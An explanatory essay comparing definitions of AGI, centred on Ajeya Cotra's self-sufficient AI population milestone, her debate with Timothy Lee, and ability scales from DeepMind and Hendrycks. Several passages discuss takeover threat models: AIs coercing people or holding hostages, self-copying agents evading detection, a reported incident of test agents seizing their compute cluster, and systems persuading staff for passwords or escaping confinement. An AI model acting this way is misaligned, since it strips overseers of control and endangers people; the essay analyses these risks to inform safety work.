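Ellen has often seen researchers state in one confident sentence that AGI alignment is solvable in principle, and has asked people what they mean. One person meant that a suitable program is mathematically possible and could run on a physical computer, whether or not humans can find it. Another meant that people solve alignment in some logically possible world. On that reading, the problem could be solvable in principle even if the only solution had required Abraham Lincoln to live past 1865. Ellen asks whether machinery that keeps changing could stay safe under the physical laws of the actual world.

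People can therefore give opposite answers without disagreeing:

| Term | Someone who says yes may mean | Someone who says no may mean |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | An agent that does expert work on servers people maintain | Self-sufficient learning machinery |
| Alignment | The agent reliably does what its users intend | A guarantee that the effects of its parts will not cause human extinction |
| In principle | Some possible program would achieve this | Physical law allows it over a thousand years or more |

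Both arguments could be right, because an agent could serve its users faithfully for thirty years and machinery that no longer needed users could still make the planet uninhabitable several centuries later.

Published definitions differ in the same way. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people avoid the bad outcomes, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and can get a significant part of them from the dangerous agents themselves. His definition doesn't require people to make every later, more powerful system safe, so his problem could have a solution even if Ellen's has none. *Position Paper* (2025), on "bounded alignment", models general intelligence on the intelligence of living agents and argues that complete alignment of powerful AGI agents is impossible even in principle. But it allows for partial alignment,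 which might be enough to prevent extinction.

The same test applies to a common argument for optimism. One commenter on *The Control Problem* wrote that humans prove alignment is possible, because human minds can represent values such as happiness and act on them. If "alignment" means having such values, this is some evidence that a machine could have them too, but it isn't evidence about Ellen's kind of alignment, because humans are made of the same materials as the rest of life and die if the air becomes unbreathable.

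### What the definition assumes

Some of the argument's force comes from defining AGI as self-sufficient, artificial machinery that learns. Since the machinery is self-sufficient, people can't stop it by withholding electricity or spare parts. It keeps changing because it learns, and its parts differ from living tissue because they are artificial. Ellen is entitled to define AGI this way, but the definition is not evidence that anyone will build such machinery.

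People might still be able to interfere with machinery that needs nothing from them, for example by inspecting its factories and destroying the parts they didn't like. Landry addresses control from outside in a dialogue called *No People as Pets*. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a layman's summary of the dialogue, says that any external form of alignment is strictly impossible in the long term. That would be a serious problem if a single failure of control were fatal, but imperfect control might be good enough if people could repair failures, as the Dutch repair their dykes.

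The argument changes considerably if AGI is defined differently, for example as an accurate predictor on servers that people run. People choose which versions to copy and which chips to make, so a version spreads only if somebody wants it. They may choose badly, for example by preferring a flattering model to an honest one, and a company may ignore the harm its product does to others. But the predictor's hardware can't evolve towards conditions that kill its technicians, because it would soon stop working without them.

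An agent with task autonomy is a harder case. The limits on monitoring also apply to it, since nobody can foresee all the effects of an agent that works unsupervised for months. If it could copy itself onto other computers, the versions best at spreading and avoiding detection would become more common, as with computer viruses, and they could do great damage. But as long as people supplied the power and the chips, programs that wiped out humanity would soon stop running too. This dependence wouldn't stop an agent from killing everyone by mistake, or because its goals didn't require it to keep running afterwards. It does remove the long process of selection that Landry and Ellen argue would lead to extinction.

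Ellen's argument applies to the AI that companies are building now only if that AI will become self-sufficient. *The Control Problem* gives an economic reason to expect this. Electric motors already outperform muscles, chips can copy and process code much faster than people can pass on knowledge, and automated factories could eventually make more motors and chips faster than people can raise children. Companies that replace workers wherever machines are cheaper might therefore eliminate one job at a time until production needs no people. This premise is about costs, robotics and what governments will permit, and someone could doubt it while accepting everything Ellen says about selection.

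## Cotra's self-sufficient AI population as a milestone for takeover risk

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra suggested that forecasters count down to a *completely self-sufficient AI population* instead of AGI, a term she thinks people keep watering down. This population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. It is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, the AIs could keep making copies of themselves until they reached a physical limit, such as the number of machines the Earth can support.

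Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, had already proposed a similar test for AGI. According to Coinlive, he asks whether an AI with robot bodies could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared. His test assumes the bodies exist and measures only what the AI can do, while Cotra's also depends on what people have built and handed over. A highly capable AI might pass Buterin's test but fail Cotra's if the world had only a few thousand robots, all used for moving boxes.

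Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Arguing with her about this economic forecast is more useful than arguing about what a word means.

Cotra's definition refers to what the AIs *could* do, so people having jobs doesn't prove that the AIs need them. Suppose human crews maintain a power grid that would run for six months without them, and the AIs could build enough repair robots in four months. The AI population would already be self-sufficient, even though people were still doing the repairs. Cotra expects a period when nobody will be sure how replaceable the last human workers are.

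### What the machines would have to do

Just to stay switched on with today's technology, the AIs would have to operate swarms of robots that continually maintained the power supply and the buildings around the chips, and replaced whatever wore out. They could at first multiply by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Planned Obsolescence describes the long chain of physical work needed for further growth: mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centres and power stations to run them. The AIs might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

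In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra debated her forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that chip making relies on thousands of components from further upstream, where companies may have less reason to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably do most of that upstream work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but models learned coding, conversation and essay writing more or less together once developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

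Automating most of the chain would not make AIs self-sufficient. If machines do 99% of the work in a chip plant and only people can do the rest, the plant makes no chips without people. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra observes that no major sector of the economy has ever been able to produce anything without people. Modern farm machinery has greatly raised yields, but it would sit idle without farmers. She uses *adequacy* for the point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves. Bare self-sufficiency is roughly adequacy in the production of AI.

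Cotra's last stage is *supremacy*, where removing the people would increase output. Buterin defines superintelligence similarly, and both writers use the example of chess, where a human adviser no longer improves a computer's play. Cotra thinks that AI systems at the supremacy stage could trivially take over the world if they wanted to. Self-sufficiency comes well before supremacy, when the machines might only barely keep themselves going.

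### The argument from dependence

Cotra's professional interest is in whether AI could take over the world. She chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because of its connection with human extinction, which one can set out like this:

1. If AIs that are not self-sufficient kill every human, they will eventually stop running.
2. AIs will not deliberately do anything that would make them stop running.
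3. Therefore AIs that are not self-sufficient will not deliberately kill every human.

The argument is valid, and its opening premise is close to true by definition. The premise would be false if "accurate predictors" replaced "self-sufficient", because an automated economy of mediocre machines could outlive us without predicting much.

The premise about what AIs will avoid is much weaker. An AI might have a goal it could achieve in a week, and so no reason to survive beyond that. It might also want to survive but wrongly conclude that it could do so without people. No AI can test this in advance, and one that had read every textbook on chip making could discover too late that the textbooks left something out. A person might also use an AI to design a pathogen, in which case the AI's goals would hardly matter. Self-sufficiency is therefore a requirement for AIs to *outlive* humanity, though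 in the Asterisk debate Cotra describes it as a seeming requirement for them to carry out full human extinction.

Even where the argument works, AIs' dependence on human workers would protect only some people. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of workers. Fifty million would be less than 1% of everyone alive. AIs that needed those workers would have a selfish reason to keep them and the people who feed them alive, but no such reason to leave them free or to spare anyone else.

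Cotra grants that AIs could take over before they are self-sufficient, while people still do the manual work. The AIs might trick or coerce people into building what the AIs need, perhaps in secret. She therefore wants to know how many people the AIs would need and how skilled those people would have to be. If the number fell to a few thousand, hostages or willing helpers would be enough. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told, at least a decade before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

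Some researchers think the danger is much closer than that. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He points to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running the test, without needing mines or power stations of their own.

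### Cotra and Lee on robots, know-how and profit

In her January post, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She meant that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AIs could probably survive and grow for centuries. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

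Lee's main reason is that physical technology takes longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee can't name any breakthrough they needed. He suspects repairs and thin profit margins held them back. Even if there were a humanoid prototype that could do everything a person can, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired copies.

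They also disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoids. Cotra suspects their "brains" are the main problem, in which case better AI could suddenly make existing bodies useful. Lee is more worried about the bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory.

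Durability matters so much because, once production is steady, the number of working robots equals yearly output multiplied by working life. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted ten years, 100 million would be working at any time. If each lasted a week, only about 190,000 would be.

Lee then asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of the work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people haven't written down. One technician may know that a certain machine needs certain settings to prevent a certain fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those jobs because it is profitable, and that future systems may learn well enough to start badly and improve by trial and error. The second reply depends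 on how much time the AIs have, since an AI that takes five years to relearn a process needs chips that last five years.

Lee wonders whether automating a chip plant would raise profits by much more than the wages saved. He supposes that the routine work is already automated and that people are mostly there to fix problems. Cotra and Collier answer that there are too few plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and a lack of trained staff hampers plans to build factories elsewhere. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable. But if undocumented expertise is what limits their number, the most valuable jobs to automate may also be the hardest.

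Lee's strongest argument concerns the last few per cent of automation. For most factory tasks, a cheap, sturdy machine bolted to the floor can do nearly everything if a person brings it the parts. Companies can therefore save most of the labour while still employing somebody at every site. Commercial incentives might push automation to 99% and leave it there, with AIs still dependent on human workers. Cotra's ten-year forecast needs companies to find the last 1% worth automating too, or AIs to automate it for their own reasons.

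She also mentions a route that avoids humanoids. A superintelligent system might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee agrees that a sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

### Robots and automated factories in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong, and the number is rising rapidly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to market research in City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. But *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that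 most are still in laboratories and showrooms. Denain and Rivière also found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so the growth is only weak evidence that the robots are becoming useful.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese wheel-bearing factory where 15 humanoid robots load and unload parts at 15 workstations, with a success rate above 98%. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. At that speed, a 2% failure rate would mean about two failures an hour for every robot, which may be fine in a factory with people around but would be serious in one without them. The robots also needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. The same report predicts that humanoids will take at least eight years to start doing skilled jobs in car making, such as assembling wiring. If AI had to rely on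 humanoids for that sort of work, this would rule out Cotra's five-year scenario but not her ten-year one.

Some robots already help make the equipment that AI runs on. A factory in Shanghai uses robotic arms to plug memory cards into servers. At a trade fair in the same city, another company's robot fitted optical parts for AI data centres to within a millimetre.

Samsung has the most ambitious plan. It wants its factories around the world to be fully or almost fully automated by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents as foremen, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). The difference between "fully" and "almost fully" could decide whether Cotra's milestone is met. At a Hyundai plant in Singapore that opened in 2023 as a showcase for automation, robots did about half of the tasks.

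Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in 2026, and Elon Musk has set a target of 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. In La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, Musk concedes that growth will be slow and that reliability is still a central obstacle. Denain and Rivière calculated in April that the world's output of *reducers*, the precision gears in a robot's joints, would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

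The supply of humanoids can grow, though. Denain and Rivière imagine demand surging at the end of 2027 because robots have become good at most manual work. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that human engineers and workers build them, and leave out the possibility that robots would speed up production by building more robots. So there could be millions of humanoids by the end of Cotra's five years if someone soon makes them useful. There is much less evidence that they would last or could repair one another.

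### Long tasks without supervision

In January Cotra wrote that AI agents lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and so did worse on long, open-ended projects. The software side has advanced quickly since then. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with about a 50% success rate. January's leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

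By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, although METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR extended its set of tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish jobs that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, progress was near the top of the range Cotra had thought likely, although the test had changed.

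A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long a model can keep running. A model may do a week's human work in an afternoon and then stop, whereas a power grid needs constant maintenance and old mistakes accumulate. METR's tasks also tend to have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Self-sufficient AIs would have to do work that is easy to check, such as getting a pump to run, and work that requires judgment, such as deciding whether a substitute alloy will last for 20 years.

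The horizons look shorter in everyday use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35% of those taking four to eight. They did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79% of the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data of this kind that the gap between benchmarks and messy real work is growing. Performance on both is rising, however, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

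AI is also speeding up its own development. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between early 2024 and late 2025, probably in large part because of AI's own research work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) quotes Cotra's reaction that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The acceleration is also evidence for her ten-year forecast if she is right that weak brains are holding robots back, but much weaker evidence if Lee is right about hands and worn-out motors.

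### What changes when a forecast means this milestone

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra described a panel on the future of AI. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and about seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade, so at least five must have said both. When Cotra questioned some of them afterwards, they switched to a weaker definition of AGI, which existing AI more or less meets.

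Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive are equally hard to compare because they refer to different capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asks two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, about AI more competent than any human expert.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
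|---|---|---|
| Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Astral Codex Ten | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
| More competent than any human expert | Kokotajlo | Over 50% before 2029 |
| More competent than any human expert | Erdil | About 20% before 2029 |
| Better than any expert at all remote work | Cotra | Probably the early 2030s |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Cotra | More likely than not by 2036 |
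| Self-sufficient AI population | Lee | Median of about 50 years |

An accurate predictor would belong above the top row, since AI may already meet that definition. An "AGI by 2030" headline could therefore describe something that exists now or something that Lee doesn't expect until the 2070s. Cotra's own two dates are close together because she thinks AIs that beat every expert at remote work could direct people to build robots for them, and might be able to produce more of themselves within a year or two. Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that ten years or more will pass between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge work and AI that does even half of it. That estimate covers the whole economy, while Cotra's covers an industry unusually keen to automate itself.

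The definition of AGI affects what a forecast warns of as well as its date. If AGI means a remote worker, "AGI within five years" is a reason to worry about office jobs, hacking and the kind of takeover Christiano describes, but people could still in principle stop the machines by refusing to work for them. If AGI means a self-sufficient AI population, people would lose that option within five years, and AIs could survive human extinction. On Landry and Ellen's view, it would also be too late by then to keep the machinery safe by any means.

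Cotra says that developers shouldn't put off alignment and control until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists. While AI still runs on hardware that people maintain, companies need to secure their models against theft, monitor AI remote workers and other agents, and keep the ability to shut them down. The milestone can help companies decide what to look for. An AI attempting a takeover today would have to reduce its dependence on people, so an agent that tried to take control of robots or a power supply without authorisation would be a warning sign.

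Cotra also wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, recording what people do, what robots do, and how many people the supply chain could lose without disrupting the AIs. Epoch AI has started on the research part, rating more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them. The map would need similar ratings for work in mines, power stations and chip plants.

With such a map, a government might decide to keep people in a few essential jobs. This would cost money, and companies would press for exemptions. It would also do little to prevent a takeover by AIs that kept those people at work. It could help protect against extinction, but only if the AIs couldn't learn the jobs before their spare parts ran out.

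## Ability scores that leave autonomy out

Whether Cotra's milestone has arrived depends on what people have built and handed over to machines. Most definitions of AGI cover only what a system can do. Under an **ability definition**, a system counts as AGI if it matches human performance over a broad set of cognitive tasks. Two groups of researchers have tried to make this measurable, and both separate a system's ability from its autonomy, meaning how much people let it do on its own. The separation is sensible, but it means that a system's score alone doesn't show whether many familiar warnings about AGI apply to it.

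### Google DeepMind's levels

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew up principles for a better one. The definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, which makes consciousness irrelevant. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. It should also depend on potential instead of deployment, so an AI that could do most accountants' work would get credit for that ability even if AI accountants were banned.

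The framework rates both performance and generality. Above "No AI" there are five levels of performance:

- *Emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- *Competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- *Expert*: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- *Exceptional*: at or above the 99th percentile
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone

Generality has only two values, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. They thought Competent AGI, which nobody had yet built, came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

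That standard is higher than it sounds. No human meets it in most fields, because the comparison is with people who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Finnish has to match the median person who knows Finnish, and one that prepares tax returns has to match the median person who can prepare them.

Morris and colleagues didn't supply a test. They expected that a general system would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks, though probably not all, and they wanted testers to keep adding new tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think generality comes in degrees and propose five levels for generality too.

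### A separate scale for autonomy

Autonomy has its own six levels, which describe how people and an AI divide the work:

| Level | Role of the AI | Examples of new risks | Ability that makes this use likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | Tool for routine parts of a task | People lose skills; established industries suffer | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant that helps when asked | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
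| 3 | Collaborator on equal terms | People treat AI as human; society changes rapidly | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert that leads, with human guidance | Mass job losses, widespread ennui | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent that works on its own | Misalignment, concentration of power | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Ability makes a level of autonomy possible, but people don't have to use that level. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, examiners may want learners to take their driving test in a car that can't. Similarly, a company could own an Exceptional AGI and use it only as a tool.

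Morris and colleagues say Level 5 implies that the agent can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people, yet they also list misalignment as a risk of Level 5. If Level 5 requires aligned behaviour, an unsupervised agent with a bad goal isn't at Level 5, and "Level 5 agents are aligned" is true by definition. It seems better to define the level by how people use a system, whether or not the system deserves their trust.

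People sometimes give AI systems autonomy before the systems have the ability listed in the last column. OpenAI gives its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although in October the agents completed fewer than half of these tasks without help. The scale is therefore more useful as advice about when autonomy is appropriate than as a forecast of when people will grant it.

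DeepMind's names for its autonomy levels aren't standard. In its scheme, a "consultant" is an AI that waits for somebody to ask for its help. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the levels describe the user's role, so the "consultant" is a person whom the agent asks for expertise while the agent plans and does most of the work. Two engineers could therefore agree to limit a system to "consultant" autonomy and build very different products.

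### What DeepMind has changed

The 2025 version of the framework renames the fourth performance level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". Legg has also described a simpler scale, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. *Minimal AGI* can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and *full AGI* covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

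*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) made a larger revision, dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI and to a large sample of people, then report a profile showing the percentage of people the AI beat on each faculty, with no overall score.

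The human comparison group has also changed, and would now represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, not only those skilled at a task. This could make a large difference for rare skills, since outperforming half of a general sample at Finnish is much easier than outperforming half of all Finnish speakers. Some physical ability is also included again, because "generation" covers the control of a robot's movements.

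Most of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in a blog post and launched a public competition to build some of them. The framework also leaves a system's *propensities*, or what it tends to do, to separate tests, so an AI could score in the 99th percentile on planning whether it used that ability to protect its users or to rob them. Burnell and colleagues say propensities will significantly affect safety, and give willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as examples.

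### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The paper measures this with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard list has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, before defining their ten domains.

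Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among its parts. In general knowledge, for example, common sense, science, social science, history and culture are worth two points each. The total is the sum of the points, and 100% means AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
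| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from new experience. Developers can hide such gaps by, for example, putting a whole project's files into a model's working memory every time it runs, or letting it search the web because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods *capability contortions*. They think the methods are brittle and won't work well for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

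Adding up the points can also hide a gap. An AI with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90%, the same as one that scored 9 out of 10 in every domain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give the first AI 0% and the second 90%. GPT-5 would also get 0%, which seems too harsh for such a useful model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead, and recommend publishing each domain's score alongside it.

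The figures are also out of date, as models have improved so much since GPT-5 that 57% is a poor guide to current ones. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using the 2025 figures in November. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition lists tasks rather than fixed questions, but graders may disagree.

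### Self-sustaining AI as a different thing

Hendrycks and colleagues list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. *Pandemic AI* can design and produce dangerous new pathogens, and *Cyberwarfare AI* can carry out complex attacks on infrastructure. *Recursive AI* can do all the research needed to build much better AI, and *Replacement AI* does almost every job better and more cheaply than people, including physical jobs. *Self-Sustaining AI* can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence.

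Self-Sustaining AI is easier to build than AGI under the self-sufficiency definition, though the two sound alike. A program that earned money online, rented servers and kept backup copies in several countries might qualify as Self-Sustaining AI even while people still ran the power stations and made the chips. The self-sufficiency definition requires machinery that would keep working without those people.

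An AI could score 100% under this definition without acquiring anything or defending itself, so the definition doesn't imply that "AGI will fight to survive." It also doesn't support the claim "This isn't AGI, so it can't get out of control," because a program could spread from server to server and protect itself with a score far below 100%. For example, the auditory domain includes musical ability, and a program can steal passwords without it.

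### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a company that sells bicycle parts runs two copies of one model. The first answers employees' questions in a chat window. The second works day and night without supervision, with $50,000 in a bank account and permission to change the company's website code. Testers give the underlying model an ability score of 80%, so both copies have the same score.

| Claim | Copy that answers questions | Copy that runs unattended |
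|---|---|---|
| It can make serious mistakes | True | True |
| Its mistakes do nothing until a person acts on them | True | False |
| It could rent more computers without asking anybody | False | True |
| It would stop if people stopped maintaining its servers | True | True |

Suppose each copy produces 15,000 answers or actions a month and one in a thousand is seriously wrong, so each makes 15 serious errors. If employees catch 90% of the first copy's errors before using its answers, that copy causes one or two harmful mistakes a month, while the second, whose actions nobody checks, causes 15. Both copies have the same ability, so the difference comes entirely from the checking. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) lists several risks that grow with autonomy in this way, including breaches of privacy and security and loss of control, but adds that efficiency may grow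 too.

The score also can't show whether either copy would resist being switched off. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, which they describe as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, but the tester supplies the goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that their definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough to count as AGI. If it is, a model that does nothing until prompted could qualify.

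Burnell and colleagues would test each copy as a complete system, including its built-in tools, which is more realistic and might give the copies different scores. But testing how well an AI can manage a bank account doesn't show whether anyone has given it access to one.

In a 2025 essay for the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this difference as *capability* versus *power*. They define capability as the ability to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people connect the system to. They conclude that people can keep AI as a tool however capable it becomes, and they expect businesses to have strong incentives to supervise it.

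The distinction is useful, but a system's ability can affect how much power it has. A sufficiently capable system might persuade an employee to give it the password, or find a flaw in the software that confines it. In the incident Christiano describes, OpenAI's agents took over the computer cluster running their test, although nobody had meant to give them control of it. People are also more tempted to stop checking a highly capable system. So the 80% score is relevant to the bicycle company's question-answering copy, even though it doesn't measure how much power that copy has today.

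### Has AGI already arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, because they could discuss many topics and do many tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that generality isn't enough if a system is often wrong. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, meaning it was very good at some things and poor at others.

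In 2026, Forrester also claimed that AGI was here, and Dean Ball said the same of Claude Opus 4.5, a claim Cotra rejected. In *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues also argued that AGI was here, using a definition that doesn't require autonomy or a body. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd found that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, clearly failed one definition, under which an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

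These people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists. If we apply Chalmers's method and ban the word, Ball's side can say that the model does a very wide range of mental work well, Cotra can say that people still do some mental work better, and both can be right. Todd recognises this, and thinks people may call Opus 4.6 an AGI if they want, since a definition is meant to pick out an important concept.

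One real disagreement remains even when the term "AGI" is banned. Some people think models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that good scaffolding would be hard to build anyway. Developers can investigate this without defining AGI, by giving the same model better scaffolding and measuring how much it improves.

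The choice of word matters when people attach safety claims to it. Someone who accepts Ball's use of "AGI" and has read elsewhere that AGI can't be controlled might conclude that Opus 4.5 can't be controlled. Someone who accepts Cotra's use might feel safer than they should, and neither person has learned what companies let the model do.

### The case for dropping the term

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is an *illusion of consensus*, in which a shared word makes people think they share a goal. Equivocation can spread through a whole field this way, because nobody asks for the definition of a word that everyone seems to understand.

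Another trap is bad science, because vague claims are hard to refute. For example, no experiment could show that a laboratory's new method isn't "a step towards AGI". A third trap, *generality debt*, is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The group recommends that researchers choose several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. It suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field needs one unifying goal, but that goal is at least as vague as AGI.

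Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI also contain judgements about what is valuable. They find it puzzling that Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which are no harder to test than mental ones. For example, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a robot can go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. The omission also matters for safety, because physical work is much of what AI still needs people for.

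Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone. The builders of the atomic bomb had a clear goal because the explosion would be unmistakable and its effects immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. A definition based on AI's effects on the world can't be checked until the technology has spread, which they think takes decades. One based on a system's inner workings is hard to test, and one based on benchmarks encourages developers to build systems that pass benchmarks. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI shouldn't change what businesses, governments or safety researchers do.

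That seems right about the announcement, but particular abilities can still warrant action. If a company discovered that its model could design a pandemic pathogen, the company should restrict access and guard the model against theft that same day, long before the technology had spread.

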